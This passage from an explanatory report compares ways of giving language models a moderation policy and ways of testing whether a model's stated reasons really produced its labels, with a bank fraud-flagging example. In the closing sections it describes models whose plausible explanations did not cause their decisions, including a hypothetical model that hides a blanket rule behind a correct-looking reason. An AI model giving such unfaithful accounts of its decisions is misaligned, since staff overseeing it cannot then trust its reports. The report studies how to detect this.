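A policy can also take the form of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,000 Bluesky posts containing text and often images. The written version gave the model definitions of the labels, the principles behind them and detailed conditions. The example version gave it the definitions, ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

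| | Full written policy | Definitions and typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. But the researchers judged only 2.7% of these posts (about 27) unsafe, so the small differences in the table mean little. Bluesky's system caught about three of the 27, and Gemini caught about 18.

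The detailed conditions in the written policy helped most. They roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. A written policy helped less when a model had already learned a fixed set of safety rules. Llama Guard 4, a safety model, scored 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general model it was based on scored 0.44.

Typical examples, the posts closest to the average for each label, worked best, and the posts most similar to the one under review worked worst. On average, the ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe posts when given typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Many of the extra errors were harmless posts labelled "rude". The bank could have the same problem if it looked up past messages similar to "Why is there a £12 charge on my statement?" and filled the prompt with fraud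 reports that mention a charge.

Including typical examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of using Gemini and GPT-5.6. Much of these increases came from images, so the bank would see smaller ones with short messages.

Neither version matched Bluesky's policy exactly. The examples came from Bluesky's decisions, and the researchers judged about 16% of the moderated posts in their benchmark to be safe, so the examples probably included some mistakes. Because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, the researchers had a language model draft many of the detailed conditions from the documentation of the image-recognition service that Bluesky uses.

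*Case as Judge* (2026) extends the example approach by keeping past cases in a library that moderators can edit. The system retrieves similar cases and classifies by a vote among their labels, so when the policy changes, moderators update the cases instead of the prompt. For the bank, a written rule with a few examples of difficult messages seems better because an investigator can read and correct it.

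### What the quoted passages reveal

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to explain their labels and quote the policy passages that supported them. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 left 50% of the policy's 177 rules unquoted, and Qwen 3.5 left 48% unquoted. When the two models chose the same label, they tended to quote the same rules most often (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58.

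The quotations help locate disagreements. When Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but their agreement with each other was low (a kappa of 0.27). This suggests that the policy often supports both readings, which is useful to know when rewriting it.

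The quotations don't show what caused the labels, because the researchers asked for quotations after the posts had been labelled. A model that has answered "rude" will naturally quote the definition of rudeness, so some of the difference in quotations follows from the difference in labels. An unquoted rule also doesn't prove that the model ignored it, since many of Bluesky's rules concern matters such as spam, copyright and stolen goods, which probably had no bearing on these posts.

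### Exceptions as a graph

A policy written as paragraphs can hide how its rules affect one another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, break policies into small rules and record the relations between them as a graph. A rule may concern the content itself, the context in which people see it, or a justification such as education. The graph has four kinds of relation, shown here with examples from the bank:

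| Relation | Effect | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule cancels another | Flag a payment the customer denies making, unless they have since recognised it |
| Gating | A rule applies only if another condition holds | Flag a relative's purchase only if the customer didn't allow it |
| Threshold | One rule moves another's boundary | After a card theft, flag payments the customer is merely unsure about |
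| Independent | Neither rule affects the other | Flag denied payments, and flag stolen cards |

The graph also shows when a message lacks the information needed to decide. Under the gating rule, "My son made this charge without asking me" gets a flag, but "My son made this charge" doesn't mention permission, so no label is justified yet. Lu and colleagues call such cases underdetermined. For the bank, a message is also underdetermined if "charge" in it could mean either a payment or an accusation.

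They built 2,166 cases, each combining an image and a text, from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They then tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, on separate steps of the decision:

| Step | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules apply (F1) | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Identify how the rules are related (F1) | 64.8% | 86.7% |
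| Recognise whether there is enough information (F1) | 64.5% | 88.9% |
| Give the right outcome in every context tested (share of cases) | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The second step asked models to name the type of relation. A model might apply an exception correctly without knowing it is called an override, so this score may understate practical ability. The last step, which doesn't have that problem, kept the image and text the same but changed the audience or the purpose. The best model got every version right in only about a third of cases.

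Adding the explicit rules and relations to the prompt did little for the third step, with effects ranging from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 3.8. The bank could instead ask the model one question per rule, such as "Does the customer deny making a payment?", and have an ordinary program combine the answers. The program would apply every exception consistently, but if the model misread "charge" when answering a question, the program would apply the rules to a wrong answer.

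### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

A model can give a plausible reason that did not affect its choice of label. The answer format in Dong and colleagues' benchmark puts the label before the reason, so unless the model reasons before answering, the reason comes too late to affect the label. Asking for the reason first allows it to affect the label but doesn't guarantee that it will.

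Staff can check part of a stated reason against the message and the rules. They can see whether "charge" refers to a battery and whether the cited rule exists and applies, which is an advantage over a heat map. GPT-4o mini's claim that the rules did not permit insults was wrong, but anyone with the list of rules could find the mistake. Staff need an experiment to find out whether the reason produced the label.

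Some experiments edit the text being classified. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) asks models to name the most important word in a news headline, black it out, or change one word so that the topic label changes. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) tests whether such an edited text helps a model identify the words that led to its label.

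*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) has a model edit a text in a way that should reverse the model's own label. The model then labels the edited text in a new conversation, where its first answer can't influence it. If the label doesn't change, the model wrongly predicted its own behaviour. The paper concludes that the explanations models generate this way are unreliable.

A successful edit may also be uninformative. Rewriting "My phone won't hold a charge" as "Somebody stole my card" would probably change the label, but it wouldn't show how the model treats "charge". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how small the edit is. Its third measure, overlap with the words that people marked as important, is closer to a test of plausibility.

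The other kind of experiment changes the rule, which is possible only because the policy is now an input. Suppose the bank takes 100 messages for which the model cited the battery rule, and labels them again in new conversations with different versions of the policy:

| Change to the policy | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Delete a rule the model didn't cite | 5 |
| Delete the battery rule | 21 |
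| Reverse it, so that the policy requires a flag for battery messages | 64 |

Deleting the cited rule changes far more labels than deleting another rule, so the citations carry some information. The 79 labels that stay the same when the cited rule is deleted don't prove that those citations were false, because the model might have several reasons to leave a battery message unflagged, each sufficient on its own. Reversing the rule is a stronger intervention, but it measures whether the model can follow the rule, not whether it relied on the rule the first time. For the 36 messages that stay unflagged even after the reversal, the model's own concept of fraud outweighs the policy.

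Published results on changing rules and contexts give little reason to trust a model's citation of the policy by itself. Dong and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that labels often failed to follow the policy, though neither group tested whether the model's stated reasons predicted its behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 kept the same flagging decision on 95% to 96% of random posts as parts of the policy were added. Since nearly all of those posts were harmless, this is weak evidence that the models ignored the additions.

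The most dangerous reasons are true of the message and cite the right rule. Suppose the bank's model never flags a message containing "phone". For "My phone won't hold a charge", its explanation is that "charge" refers to a battery, and staff see nothing wrong. The model would also miss "My phone was on charge when somebody took it and emptied my account", because it also contains "phone". Staff would find the fault by running the functional test with the second message, but not by reading the explanation for the first.
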